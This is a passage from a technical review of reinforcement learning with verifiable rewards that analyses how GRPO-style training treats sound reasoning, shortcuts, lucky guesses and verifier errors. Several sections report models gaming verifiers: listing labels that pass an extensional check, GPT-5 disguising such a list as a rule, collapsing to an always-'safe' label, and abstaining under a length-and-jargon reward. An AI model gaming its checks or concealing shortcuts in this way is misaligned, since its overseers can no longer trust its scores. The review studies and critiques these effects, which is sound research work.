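The first premise is almost true by definition, because Wen and colleagues count reasoning as sound only if it is logically accurate and complete. Such reasoning nearly always ends in the correct answer, so α should be close to 1. It could be lower if the model copies its result incorrectly, runs out of tokens before stating it, or is graded against a faulty answer key.

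However, the same definition counts every derivation with a fatal slip as flawed, which obscures the model's choice of approach, and training affects that choice. A model starts deriving a formula or guessing from a pattern before it is clear whether the attempt will work. Suppose that attempts to derive the answer succeed 60% of the time and a shortcut succeeds 95% of the time. Trying to derive the answer then has a lower expected reward than taking the shortcut, even if every completed sound argument is correct. The last row of the table describes this situation if "sound" refers to the approach instead of the finished text.

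Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a model's reasoning one step at a time. For each step, they divide the chance of eventual success if the model takes it by the chance if it doesn't. They prove that training makes the step more likely if this ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. The step's correctness matters only through its effect on the final result.

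They also give a simple case in which the correct first step can be less likely to succeed than the incorrect one. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The verifier always accepts "1, 1", accepts "2, 2" only if the prompt was 1, and rejects everything else. The correct method is to write 1 both times. At the start, the model writes 1 with probability q at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability q, because it must write another 1. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − q)/2, because it must write another 2 and the prompt must have been 1. The correct first digit is more likely to succeed only if q > (1 − q)/2, which means q > 1/3.

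With q = 0.25, for example, the correct first digit leads to success 25% of the time and the incorrect one 37.5%. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training from any starting value below 1/3 converges to always writing "2, 2", which succeeds 50% of the time. From any starting value above 1/3, it converges to the correct method, which always succeeds. A weak model can use the correct method but seldom completes it, so the correct first digit earns less reward on average than the incorrect one.

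They also prove that if the correct choice at each step always improves the chance of success by at least some fixed ratio, training finds the whole correct sequence, and the number of updates grows only with the square of the sequence's length. They argue that most reasoning problems meet this condition, since a wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely. The exceptions include parity problems, which ask whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In these problems, a partly correct method does no better than chance, and the benefit of each correct step shrinks exponentially with the length of the input. The proofs cover a simplified algorithm that trains only on accepted responses, and a model that selects among ready-made operations. They therefore show that both outcomes are possible under outcome rewards, but not how often each occurs in a real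 language model.

The premise can also fail because α and β are equal. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that models can solve many tasks in ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, without writing any reasoning. On some tasks, cutting the reasoning short barely changed the trained model's answers. If the written reasoning is unrelated to success, then α = β, both expected advantages are zero, and the reward does not push the text in either direction. Accuracy can still rise, because the update can improve whatever computation produces the answer.

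Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their first premise may fail, since a bias from pretraining might happen to give correct answers and training could then reinforce it. They suggest addressing this with human feedback or guidance from other models' solutions. They also use the theorem to explain why DeepSeek's approach worked poorly on a 32-billion-parameter model, saying that worse starting values of p, α and β led it to a suboptimal solution. This explanation doesn't fit the theorem well. As long as α > β, sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage from any starting share above zero, so a low p or a narrow gap between α and β could slow progress but not reverse it. To explain a suboptimal solution, they would need a case in which the premise fails.

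### Does the group have to be large?

For the signs in the theorem, the large-group premise turns out to be unnecessary when rewards are 1 or 0. Let a be the average advantage of an accepted rollout and −b that of a rejected one, at whatever group size the trainer uses. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so μa = (1 − μ)b. The other rollouts are independent of whether this one is sound, so a and b are the same for sound and flawed reasoning. The expected advantage of a sound rollout is therefore

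αa − (1 − α)b = a(α − μ)/(1 − μ)

This is positive whenever α > μ, even in a group of two. (The derivation extends the proof by Wen and colleagues, which covers only the large-group limit.) In the first case in the table, the expected advantage of sound reasoning is about +1.08 with eight rollouts, compared with +1.18 in a very large group.

*MC-GRPO* (2026) warns that a noisy mean reward can flip the sign of an advantage in small groups, so that training penalises good rollouts and reinforces bad ones. Its example is a rollout with a reward of 0.5, which is above the mean of one group and below the mean of another. The warning applies to graded rewards, including many process rewards, but not to a strict pass-or-fail check, because a reward of 1 can never be below the group's mean and a reward of 0 can never be above it.

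Small groups make training noisier and weaken the signal from hard problems. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) notes that the random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so halving them takes four times as many rollouts. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight gives 93% of the large-group update on a problem the model solves half the time, but only 54% on one it solves 5% of the time. Reaching 95% on the harder problem would take 69 rollouts. An unlucky series of groups can therefore favour flawed reasoning for a while, even if training favours sound reasoning on average.

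### When a shortcut gains

The theorem treats all flawed reasoning as one category, but a model may have several flawed methods with very different success rates. By the same equations, a method that succeeds with probability s has an expected advantage of (s − μ)/σ, so training reinforces it whenever s is above the group mean μ. This can happen even when flawed reasoning as a whole has a negative expected advantage. The condition follows from the equations of Wen and colleagues, but they do not report it.

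For example, suppose that a model handles a problem in three ways:

| Method | Share of rollouts | Success rate | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 20% | 0.9 | +1.13 |
| Shortcut | 20% | 0.6 | +0.50 |
| Guessing | 60% | 0.1 | −0.54 |

The mean reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. The two kinds of flawed reasoning, the shortcut and guessing, together succeed 22.5% of the time and have an expected advantage of −0.28. The theorem holds, but the shortcut still gains because most of the other responses are guesses, which pull the mean reward below the shortcut's 60% success rate.

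The shortcut loses its advantage if sound reasoning becomes common enough. With 60% sound reasoning, 30% shortcuts and 10% guessing, the mean reward is 0.73 and the shortcut's expected advantage is −0.29. The expected advantage becomes negative when the mean rises above 0.6, the shortcut's success rate. Shortcuts and guesses alone can't raise the mean above that, so this happens only if the model also uses a better method.

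Sound reasoning might rarely appear in the rollouts. If 90% of the rollouts use the shortcut, 9% are guesses and only 1% are sound, the mean reward is 0.558. Sound reasoning then has an expected advantage of +0.69, and the shortcut only +0.08. But a group of eight contains a sound rollout less than 8% of the time, so most updates can't reinforce sound reasoning. And if a shortcut works 95% of the time on the training problems, it has a higher expected advantage at every stage of training than sound reasoning that works 90% of the time.

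A positive advantage also doesn't guarantee that a method's share will grow, because shares must add up to 100%. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection among ways of solving a problem. In their simplified model, each method has a single adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If two methods have the same advantage, an update raises the score of the more common one more, since it appears in more rollouts. When their equation is applied to the three methods at shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the mean reward is 0.57 and the shortcut still has a slightly positive advantage, but its share falls because the score for sound reasoning rises much faster. The larger updates for common methods help sound reasoning here, but they would help the shortcut if it were the common method.

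This matters most when two methods succeed equally often. Suppose a model solves a problem by valid reasoning in 30% of its rollouts, recites a memorised answer with a bogus derivation in 40%, and fails in the other 30%. The two successful methods have identical advantages, and both become more common at first. But Rad and colleagues prove that in their mathematical model, the successful method that starts out most common eventually takes over completely. Here that is recitation, though valid reasoning would take over if the two starting shares were swapped. They assume unlimited rollouts and a separate score for each method, whereas a language model uses the same weights for many problems, so valid reasoning might gain from succeeding on other problems where the model has no answer to recite.

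### What dividing by the standard deviation adds

Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update on a single prompt depends on the difference between two averages. The first is the average direction in which the weights would have to move to make the accepted rollouts more likely, and the second is the same average for the rejected rollouts. The update is the first minus the second, with the difference multiplied by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the trainer doesn't divide the advantages by σ, as in Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is σ² instead.

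In a group of eight with four successes, σ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.25. With one success, σ is 0.33 and σ² is 0.11. The group with one success therefore has 66% as much weight as the evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO. A single lucky guess also counts for less under Dr. GRPO, where its advantage is 1.75 times that of a success in the evenly split group (0.875 versus 0.5). Under GRPO, it is 2.65 times as large.

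Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO partly to remove this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions, which they call a difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with very large groups, Big-Math problems with a solve rate below 10% or above 90% receive 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the figures were 17.0% and 14.3%. The extra weight can be useful. In the same simulation, the initially hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. But each simulated prompt had just one adjustable number and involved no reasoning that could be flawed, so every success was worth reinforcing.

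Because σ is always positive, dividing by it never changes which methods gain on a particular prompt, but it can change which habits gain across many prompts. Suppose a shortcut works 30% of the time on every problem. Half of the problems are hard, with a mean reward of 0.1, and half are moderate, with a mean of 0.5. Without the division, the shortcut's expected advantage is +0.2 on the hard problems and −0.2 on the moderate ones, which cancel out if the model uses it equally often on both. With the division, these become +0.67 and −0.40, so the shortcut gains overall. On easy problems with a mean of 0.9, however, the division lowers the shortcut's expected advantage from −0.6 to −2.0. Whether the division helps or hurts a shortcut therefore depends on the mix of problems.

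Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division of each rollout's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues point out that this division favours short responses among correct ones and penalises long responses less among incorrect ones. A correct guess of 100 tokens and a correct derivation of 1,000 tokens have the same advantage, but each token of the guess has ten times the weight. GRPO therefore treats correct rollouts equally only in their advantage, and dividing by length can favour answers with little reasoning.

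In small experiments, these changes have had little effect on accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and standard GRPO reached 52.6% in one. Wang and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on MATH and tested it on eight benchmarks, where GRPO averaged 34.24% and Dr. GRPO 34.23%. With a three-billion-parameter model and a harder set of tests, GRPO averaged 42.80% and Dr. GRPO 42.51%.

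Wang and colleagues propose a different change, SignBalance, which gives every accepted rollout the same advantage regardless of how many others in its group succeed. With it, the smaller model averaged 36.61% and the larger one 43.78%. They attribute the gains to less reinforcement of lucky guesses, because the smaller model improved most on tests with a short list of possible answers. This explanation is plausible but not well established. SignBalance still gives a lucky guess the same weight as a derivation in the same group. The smaller model also did almost as well with DAPO, which still divides by the standard deviation, averaging 36.27%. Two of the larger gains over GRPO, on SAT and AMC questions, probably amount to only four questions each, since the percentages fit test sets of 64 and 83 questions. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often correct answers came from sound reasoning,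 so we can't tell from the scores whether the model guessed less.

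## When the reward checks only a label

Some tasks require only a label, such as whether a post breaks a platform's rules or whether a program has a security flaw. A label-level reward is 1 if the model picks the right label from a short list and 0 if it doesn't. With two equally common labels, a random guess earns the reward half the time. A random guess is right 25% of the time on a question with four options, but only 0.1% of the time on an AIME problem, which has 1,000 possible answers.

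In Wen and colleagues' equations, frequent lucky guesses shrink the advantage of sound reasoning but don't reverse it as long as sound reasoning succeeds more often. The advantage can reverse if a simple rule does better than a coin flip. If 87% of the correct labels are "no", a model that always answers "no" gets an average reward of 0.87. A model can also learn to use surface cues, which are features of the prompt that correlate with the label. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in eight datasets that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The questions are about short stories, and the answer is usually a place in the story or one of a few options. They asked a language model to propose shortcuts, ran each one as a simple program, and checked for telltale wording. They found strong cues in four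 of the eight datasets.

In ExploreToM, answering with the only room the story mentions or emphasises works as a rule for 58% of the questions and is right on 98% of those. For the other 42%, answering with the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Adding a third rule for questions about the beginning of the story raises overall accuracy to 91%. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, gets 62% right before GRPO training. Since GRPO reinforces any method whose success rate is above the group's mean reward, it will strongly reinforce these rules if the model starts to use them.

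### Rules that only list the answers

A verifier may check only labels even when the model has to write something longer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound. The models had to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The standard method, called extensional verification, applies the rule to the trains and checks that it picks out every eastbound train and no westbound one.

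The verifier also accepts a list of facts, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", because all the labels match. The list contains no pattern that could be used to classify a new train. This is an exploitable error, which is a verifier error that a model can learn to trigger. Some of the models wrote plain lists. GPT-5 wrote a list in the form of a rule, which said that a train is eastbound if it has any of several named cars, from car 0_1 to car 10_1. Helff and colleagues worry that training may encourage models to conceal their shortcuts. GPT-5's answer is weak evidence of this, because the instructions asked for a rule and a model could have used this form just to follow them.

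To detect the lists, the researchers rename the trains and cars but leave their colours and other attributes unchanged. Train 0 might become t1. They then check the model's original output against the renamed trains, a test they call isomorphic verification. The red-car rule still works, but the list fails because it refers to train 0, which no longer exists. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. The test needs only the output, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are private.

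Each model attempted 250 tasks at each of four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Shortcuts: basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
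| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, took no shortcuts at all.

The lists can make a weak model look strong. On the hard tasks, GPT-5-nano found a real rule 3% of the time and took a shortcut 74% of the time. The standard verifier would therefore score it at about 77%, compared with about 50% for GPT-5.

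For GPT-5-mini, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high (the counts by difficulty add up to 83). Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use some of the extra computation to find shortcuts. But the number of real solutions rose much more, from about 550 of the 1,000 tasks at low effort to about 800 at high.

The zero counts are weaker evidence than they appear that shortcuts are specific to RLVR. GPT-5-nano produced about three quarters of all the shortcuts, two Olmo models trained with RLVR produced none, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The Olmo models allow a closer comparison, because Olmo-3.1 32B had the same setup as Olmo-3 32B but more RLVR. Olmo-3.1 32B took 13 shortcuts, while Olmo-3 32B took none.

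The best evidence of cause comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the train tasks for about 500 steps, one with the extensional verifier and one with the isomorphic verifier. In the extensional run, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the isomorphic run, the gap stayed near zero. Nothing else differed between the runs, so the weaker check very probably caused the shortcuts. However, there was only one run per verifier. The isomorphic score also levelled off rather than fell, so the gap alone isn't the reversal that the strict definition of reward hacking requires.

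These results all come from logic puzzles about trains, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether they extend to mathematics or other kinds of reasoning. The renaming remedy is also limited, because it requires the model to output a rule that a program can apply again. If the output is only "yes", there is no rule to reapply, and a reasoned "yes" is identical to a guessed one.

### Deciding whether to speak

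In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to follow a conversation among several people and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the correct label about 13% of the time, for instance when someone has said something false. They rewarded the model only for making the correct decision, not for the reasoning it wrote first.

Training brought no real improvement. The macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for speaking and staying silent, fell from 0.536 to 0.520. The model missed fewer chances to speak (39.5%, down from 57.9%) but more often interrupted unnecessarily (32.9%, up from 23.2%). Its ability to tell the two situations apart hardly changed. The chance that it ranked a moment for speaking above a moment for silence was 63.7% before training and 64.0% after, while random ranking would give 50%. A version fine-tuned to decide without reasoning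 did better, with a macro-F1 of 0.620.

A likely cause is that the rollouts rarely disagree. With only two options, all eight rollouts often choose the same one, which leaves GRPO without a learning signal. In this experiment, about 15 of every 16 groups had identical rewards. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes the same problem in text classification. It adds examples of rare classes and then discards the unanimous groups. This reached peak performance three to five times faster than adding the examples alone.

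Mendi and Bent made sampling more random, doubled the group size to 16 and trained for longer. This cut the share of groups with identical rewards to about 3 in 16, but performance levelled off at about the same point as before. The test during training had only 60 items, so it could have missed a small gain, but a shortage of training signal doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Changing the reward to penalise missed opportunities only shifted the balance of errors. The model then missed 15.8% of its chances to speak and interrupted 79.0% of the time when it should have been silent.

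The experiment also showed no sign that the label-level reward made the explanations worse. The model's stated reason for speaking, such as correcting a fact or defining a term, fell into the correct one of five categories 42.5% of the time after training, up from 37.8%. Mendi and Bent found that repeating the training with different random seeds changed the results more than changing the reward did, so a difference this small may be noise. They also caution that a more accurate explanation need not be the real basis for the model's decision.

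### A legal model that stopped answering

If a yes-or-no answer earns 1 when it matches the label and 0 otherwise, a missing answer earns 0 and a random guess earns 0.5 on average, so a model has no reason to abstain. It may have a reason to abstain if the reward ignores the label. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, and rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, regardless of whether its answer was right.

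The share of responses with an answer in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Accuracy, which counts a missing answer as wrong, fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. But the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set the trained model got one of five right.

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that abstaining is the best response to such a reward. The proof assumes that the model can write equally long, citation-filled text with or without a final answer. But under that assumption, a long response that ends in "Answer: Yes" gets the same reward as one with no answer. Abstaining outscores only short responses, such as a bare "Yes".

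The length limit may be a simpler explanation for the missing answers. Responses could be no longer than 256 tokens, the answer had to come last, and the reward for length kept growing past that limit. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so the limit probably cut off many responses before they reached the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell this apart from a learned preference for not committing to an answer. Testing the same model with a higher limit would help settle the question. Until then, the claim that the behavior is "strategic" is unproven. The study also used only one training run.

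One proposed remedy is to add points for a right answer and subtract the same number for a wrong one. A coin flip would then earn the same score on average as no answer, which would remove the incentive to guess.

### Flagging code without finding the flaw

The most direct comparison of label-level rewards with more detailed ones comes from software security. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to find vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Every vulnerable piece of code in their dataset is paired with its patched version. They first fine-tuned the model on correct analyses by a larger model, then compared four rewards under GRPO:

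| What the reward checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable or not | Ended below the fine-tuned starting model |
| Type of vulnerability | Fell sharply, as the model called nearly everything safe |
| Root cause, assessed by a language model | Improved |
| Type, location and explanation, using a rubric for each example | Improved faster |

Asking for a more specific label made the problem worse. The dataset covers 179 types of vulnerability, so naming the right one is hard, whereas "safe" is correct for every patched example. This kind of collapse can happen even with a long list of possible answers if one answer is easy to give and very often right.

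Li and colleagues attribute the poor result of the yes-or-no reward to lucky guesses. They examined 400 responses from Qwen3-4B, of which 138 correctly called the code vulnerable. Of these, 122 named the wrong type of vulnerability, though about eight of them still identified the right cause. The other 16 named the right type, but nine of them gave the wrong cause. Only about 15 of the 138 responses (11%) had found the known flaw, but a yes-or-no reward would have reinforced all 138. The share that found a real flaw may be somewhat higher, because code can contain vulnerabilities that the dataset doesn't record. A model trained to detect errors in reasoning also learned to guess yes or no (see "Effects on accuracy in ordinary training runs").

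The main score in these experiments gives the model credit only if it identifies the root cause in the vulnerable version and doesn't report the same flaw in the patched one. The fine-tuned model scored 14.95%, an earlier method with a yes-or-no reward scored 11.52%, and the model trained with the rubric reward scored 21.08%. A second judge model put the last figure at 20.89%, so the gain didn't come only from satisfying the judge used in training. The score favours rewards that check the root cause, and it doesn't measure whether yes-or-no accuracy also fell. But it does show that training on the label left the model worse at the task its users care about. The evidence is limited to one small model and two closely related programming languages.

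### When explanations get worse, and when they don't

Experiments by Zhong and colleagues suggest that training data matters a great deal. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on theory-of-mind questions, with one reward for the right answer and another for the right format. Language models rated the logic of the trained model's reasoning out of 10.

| Training data | Accuracy on the same dataset | Logic rating | Accuracy on a different dataset |
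|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM (strong cues) | 62.0% → 94.3% | 4.5 → 1.0 | 43.6% → 35.3% (Hi-ToM) |
| OpenToM (no strong cues found) | 46.4% → 89.1% | 4.2 → 8.3 | 67.5% → 70.4% (ToMATO) |

When the data offered an easy cue, the model learned to answer correctly with almost no logic, and it did worse elsewhere. When the data had no such cue, the same reward improved both the answers and the reasoning. The improved reasoning contained useful information. When the researchers removed the final answer and gave the rest to the untrained model, its accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%.

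The cues also affected supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ExploreToM answers lowered accuracy on Hi-ToM to 34.2%, slightly below the result for GRPO. Training without written reasoning is a useful check for such cues. Without reasoning, the model did a little better on ExploreToM than with it (96.1% versus 94.3%), but much worse on OpenToM (78.7% versus 89.1%).

Measuring only one aspect of explanation quality can hide a decline in another. On ExploreToM, the rating for faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8 while the logic rating fell sharply. Faithfulness rose because the trained model wrote so little that it had few opportunities to invent anything.

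Model size may matter too. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained several sizes of Qwen2.5 on questions from ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%, but its responses became 88% shorter and often just repeated the answer instead of reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model kept writing full explanations, and GPT-4.1's rating of them rose from 0.515 to 0.717 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 3-billion-parameter model's responses became shorter, but their rating still rose from 0.423 to 0.598, so shorter reasoning isn't always worse.

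The result for the larger model is surprising because both datasets contain strong cues. According to Zhong and colleagues, a single rule answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions correctly. One possible reason for the result is that Lu and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions, after early tests suggested that these questions impaired the learning of correct reasoning. In ExploreToM, "yes" is the answer to 22% of all questions and "no" to 4%, so always answering "yes" would be right on about 85% of the yes-or-no questions. Lu and colleagues also used a learning rate 40 times lower than Zhong and colleagues did. Neither group tested the effects of these differences separately.

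Content moderation has produced similarly mixed results. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a reward for matching the label soon stopped improving accuracy, and explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, sometimes with no real content before the verdict. GRPO's division by response length, which favours short correct responses, may contribute to the shortening. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), which covers hateful and propagandistic memes, added a reward for reaching a minimum length. This made training more stable, but it can't ensure that the added words are relevant. By contrast, *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) reports that its model's summaries stayed faithful and fluent with only a right-or-wrong reward and a KL penalty. Zhong and colleagues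 obtained better reasoning on OpenToM without a KL penalty, so the penalty isn't always necessary.

Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found improvement in a medical study, *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*. They trained three small models to list which of 13 findings a chest X-ray report describes, first fine-tuning them on the labels alone and then applying GRPO with a reward for accuracy and format. Compared with fine-tuning alone, GRPO improved the F1 score in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. It also improved two measures of reasoning in eight of nine: the share of true findings that the reasoning mentioned and the share of predicted findings that it supported.

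Two radiologists compared explanations for 50 reports without knowing which model had written them. One preferred the GRPO version in 30 cases and the fine-tuned version in 17. The other preferred the GRPO version in 18 cases and the fine-tuned version in 11, and had no preference in 21. If the explanations were equally good, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% and 26% of the time, respectively, so neither result alone is strong evidence of a difference in quality.

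The comparison also starts from a low baseline, because fine-tuning on labels had wiped out the reasoning of one model, Llama, and GRPO only partly restored it. The task is harder to guess than a yes-or-no question, since 13 optional findings allow 8,192 lists. Wei and colleagues got better reasoning by fine-tuning on 200 written explanations instead of GRPO, but the resulting labels were generally less accurate.

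## When verifier errors delay, cap or destroy learning

A verifier can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. The earlier sections mostly dealt with wrong outputs that were accepted. A false rejection can happen when a checker compares text and fails a response for giving 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. The damage depends partly on how often such errors happen and partly on whether they follow a pattern.

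*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on some feature of the response. For example, a verifier that reverses 10% of its verdicts at random makes random errors, while one that accepts every response containing a certain word makes systematic errors. Systematic errors can become more or less common during training because the model can learn to trigger or avoid them, whereas random errors stay equally common.

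### Why random errors weaken the signal

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The difference between them is called Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has J = 1. If J = 0, the verifier accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, and if J is negative, it accepts wrong ones at a higher rate.

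Wen and colleagues' algebra also applies here if correct and wrong answers replace sound and flawed reasoning, TPR replaces α, and FPR replaces β. If c is the share of rollouts that are correct, a correct rollout's expected reward is (1 − c) × J above the group mean, and a wrong one's is c × J below it. The difference is J, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, the expected advantages of correct and wrong rollouts differ by J/σ. If half the rollouts are correct, this gap is 2 with a perfect verifier. With a verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the gap is about 1.41.

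In January 2026, Rad and colleagues used this result to predict how training ends. If J is above zero, accuracy rises to 100%, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, accuracy drifts without improving, and if J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

The prediction assumes that the model sometimes finds the correct answer before training and that there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the pull toward the reference model eventually balances the effect of the reward, and accuracy settles below 100% at a level that depends on J. Longer training therefore can't fully make up for a poor verifier.

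Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with GRPO, in groups of eight and without a KL penalty. They changed the unit tests' verdicts at random, separately for each rollout, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training | Change (points) |
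|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The claim that errors affect only the speed of learning is less well supported, because the noisy runs were still 2 to 6 points behind the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell from these runs where accuracy would have ended up.

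The collapse is also surprisingly large. In Rad and colleagues' equation, speed is proportional to J, yet a J of −0.1 harmed the model far more than a J of 0.3 helped it. They suggest that as the model gets worse, more of its responses exceed the length limit and receive no reward, which lowers J further.

The two rows with J = 0.3 show that accepted errors harmed learning more than false rejections in this experiment. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas predict faster convergence without false rejections, and the run without them did worse. The division by σ explains the result better. When most answers are wrong, accepting 70% of the wrong ones makes the rewards vary much more, and the larger σ shrinks the gap. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the gap in a very large group is 0.68 with the accepted errors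 and 1.56 with the false rejections. In groups of eight, the gaps are about 0.60 and 0.75. The order reverses once the model is right more than half the time, so false rejections should do more harm late in training or on easy problems.

### How much random error training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a model could still learn when many of its rewards were wrong. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the problems, applying each reversal to all four rollouts for that problem. With rewards reversed on 40% of problems (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors. At 50% (J = 0), training failed.

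However, another of their experiments suggests that this score is a weak test of tolerance. When they rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First I need to", whatever its answer, accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, before the responses grew so long that many never reached an answer. Most of the climb from 5% therefore didn't require checking the answers (random rewards can also raise scores; see "Whether the reasoning improves along with the answers"). Checking them added only about 5.6 points at the peak, and reversing 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points, or about two thirds.

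Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied reversed test results under GRPO by training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests passed. If the verifier reverses every test result in a group, each advantage changes sign but keeps its size. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times its normal value, or 60% at p = 0.2.

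The average validation score late in training was 0.890 with a perfect verifier. It stayed within one point of that at reversal rates up to 20%, then fell by 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. At 40%, the share of problems solved at the first attempt dropped from 81.4% to 75.6%, although the share solved within 16 attempts did not fall. The tolerance may be lower than these averages suggest, because the validation set had only 90 problems and the 95% interval at a 20% reversal rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Some of the improvement over the untrained model, which scored 0.487, came from learning to end responses with a code block, which the model learned from a separate penalty that the reversals never affected.

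Verifier errors on individual rollouts lowered scores more than errors on whole groups. The best score was 0.900 with clean training. With a 10% error rate, it was 0.891 when the verifier reversed whole groups, 0.864 when it reversed single rollouts and 0.854 when it reversed single tests. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but GLM4 9B, a model from another family, showed the same pattern.

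A likely reason is the effect on problems that the model already solves. If rewards are 1 or 0 and all eight rollouts are correct, reversing the whole group gives every rollout 0 and produces no update. If the verifier instead reverses each rollout's reward independently with probability 10%, the group stays unanimous only 43% of the time. Otherwise, the update penalises some correct responses and reinforces others. When only one response is rejected, its advantage is −2.65. These effects cancel out on average, but they add noise and become more common as the model solves more problems. This disagrees with Lv and colleagues, who reversed whole questions because they expected errors in separate rollouts only to slow convergence.

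Errors in real checkers are partly correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a rule-based checker that found a correlation of 0.53 between its failures within a group of eight rollouts. Some of this correlation may arise because all eight rollouts attempt the same hard problem.

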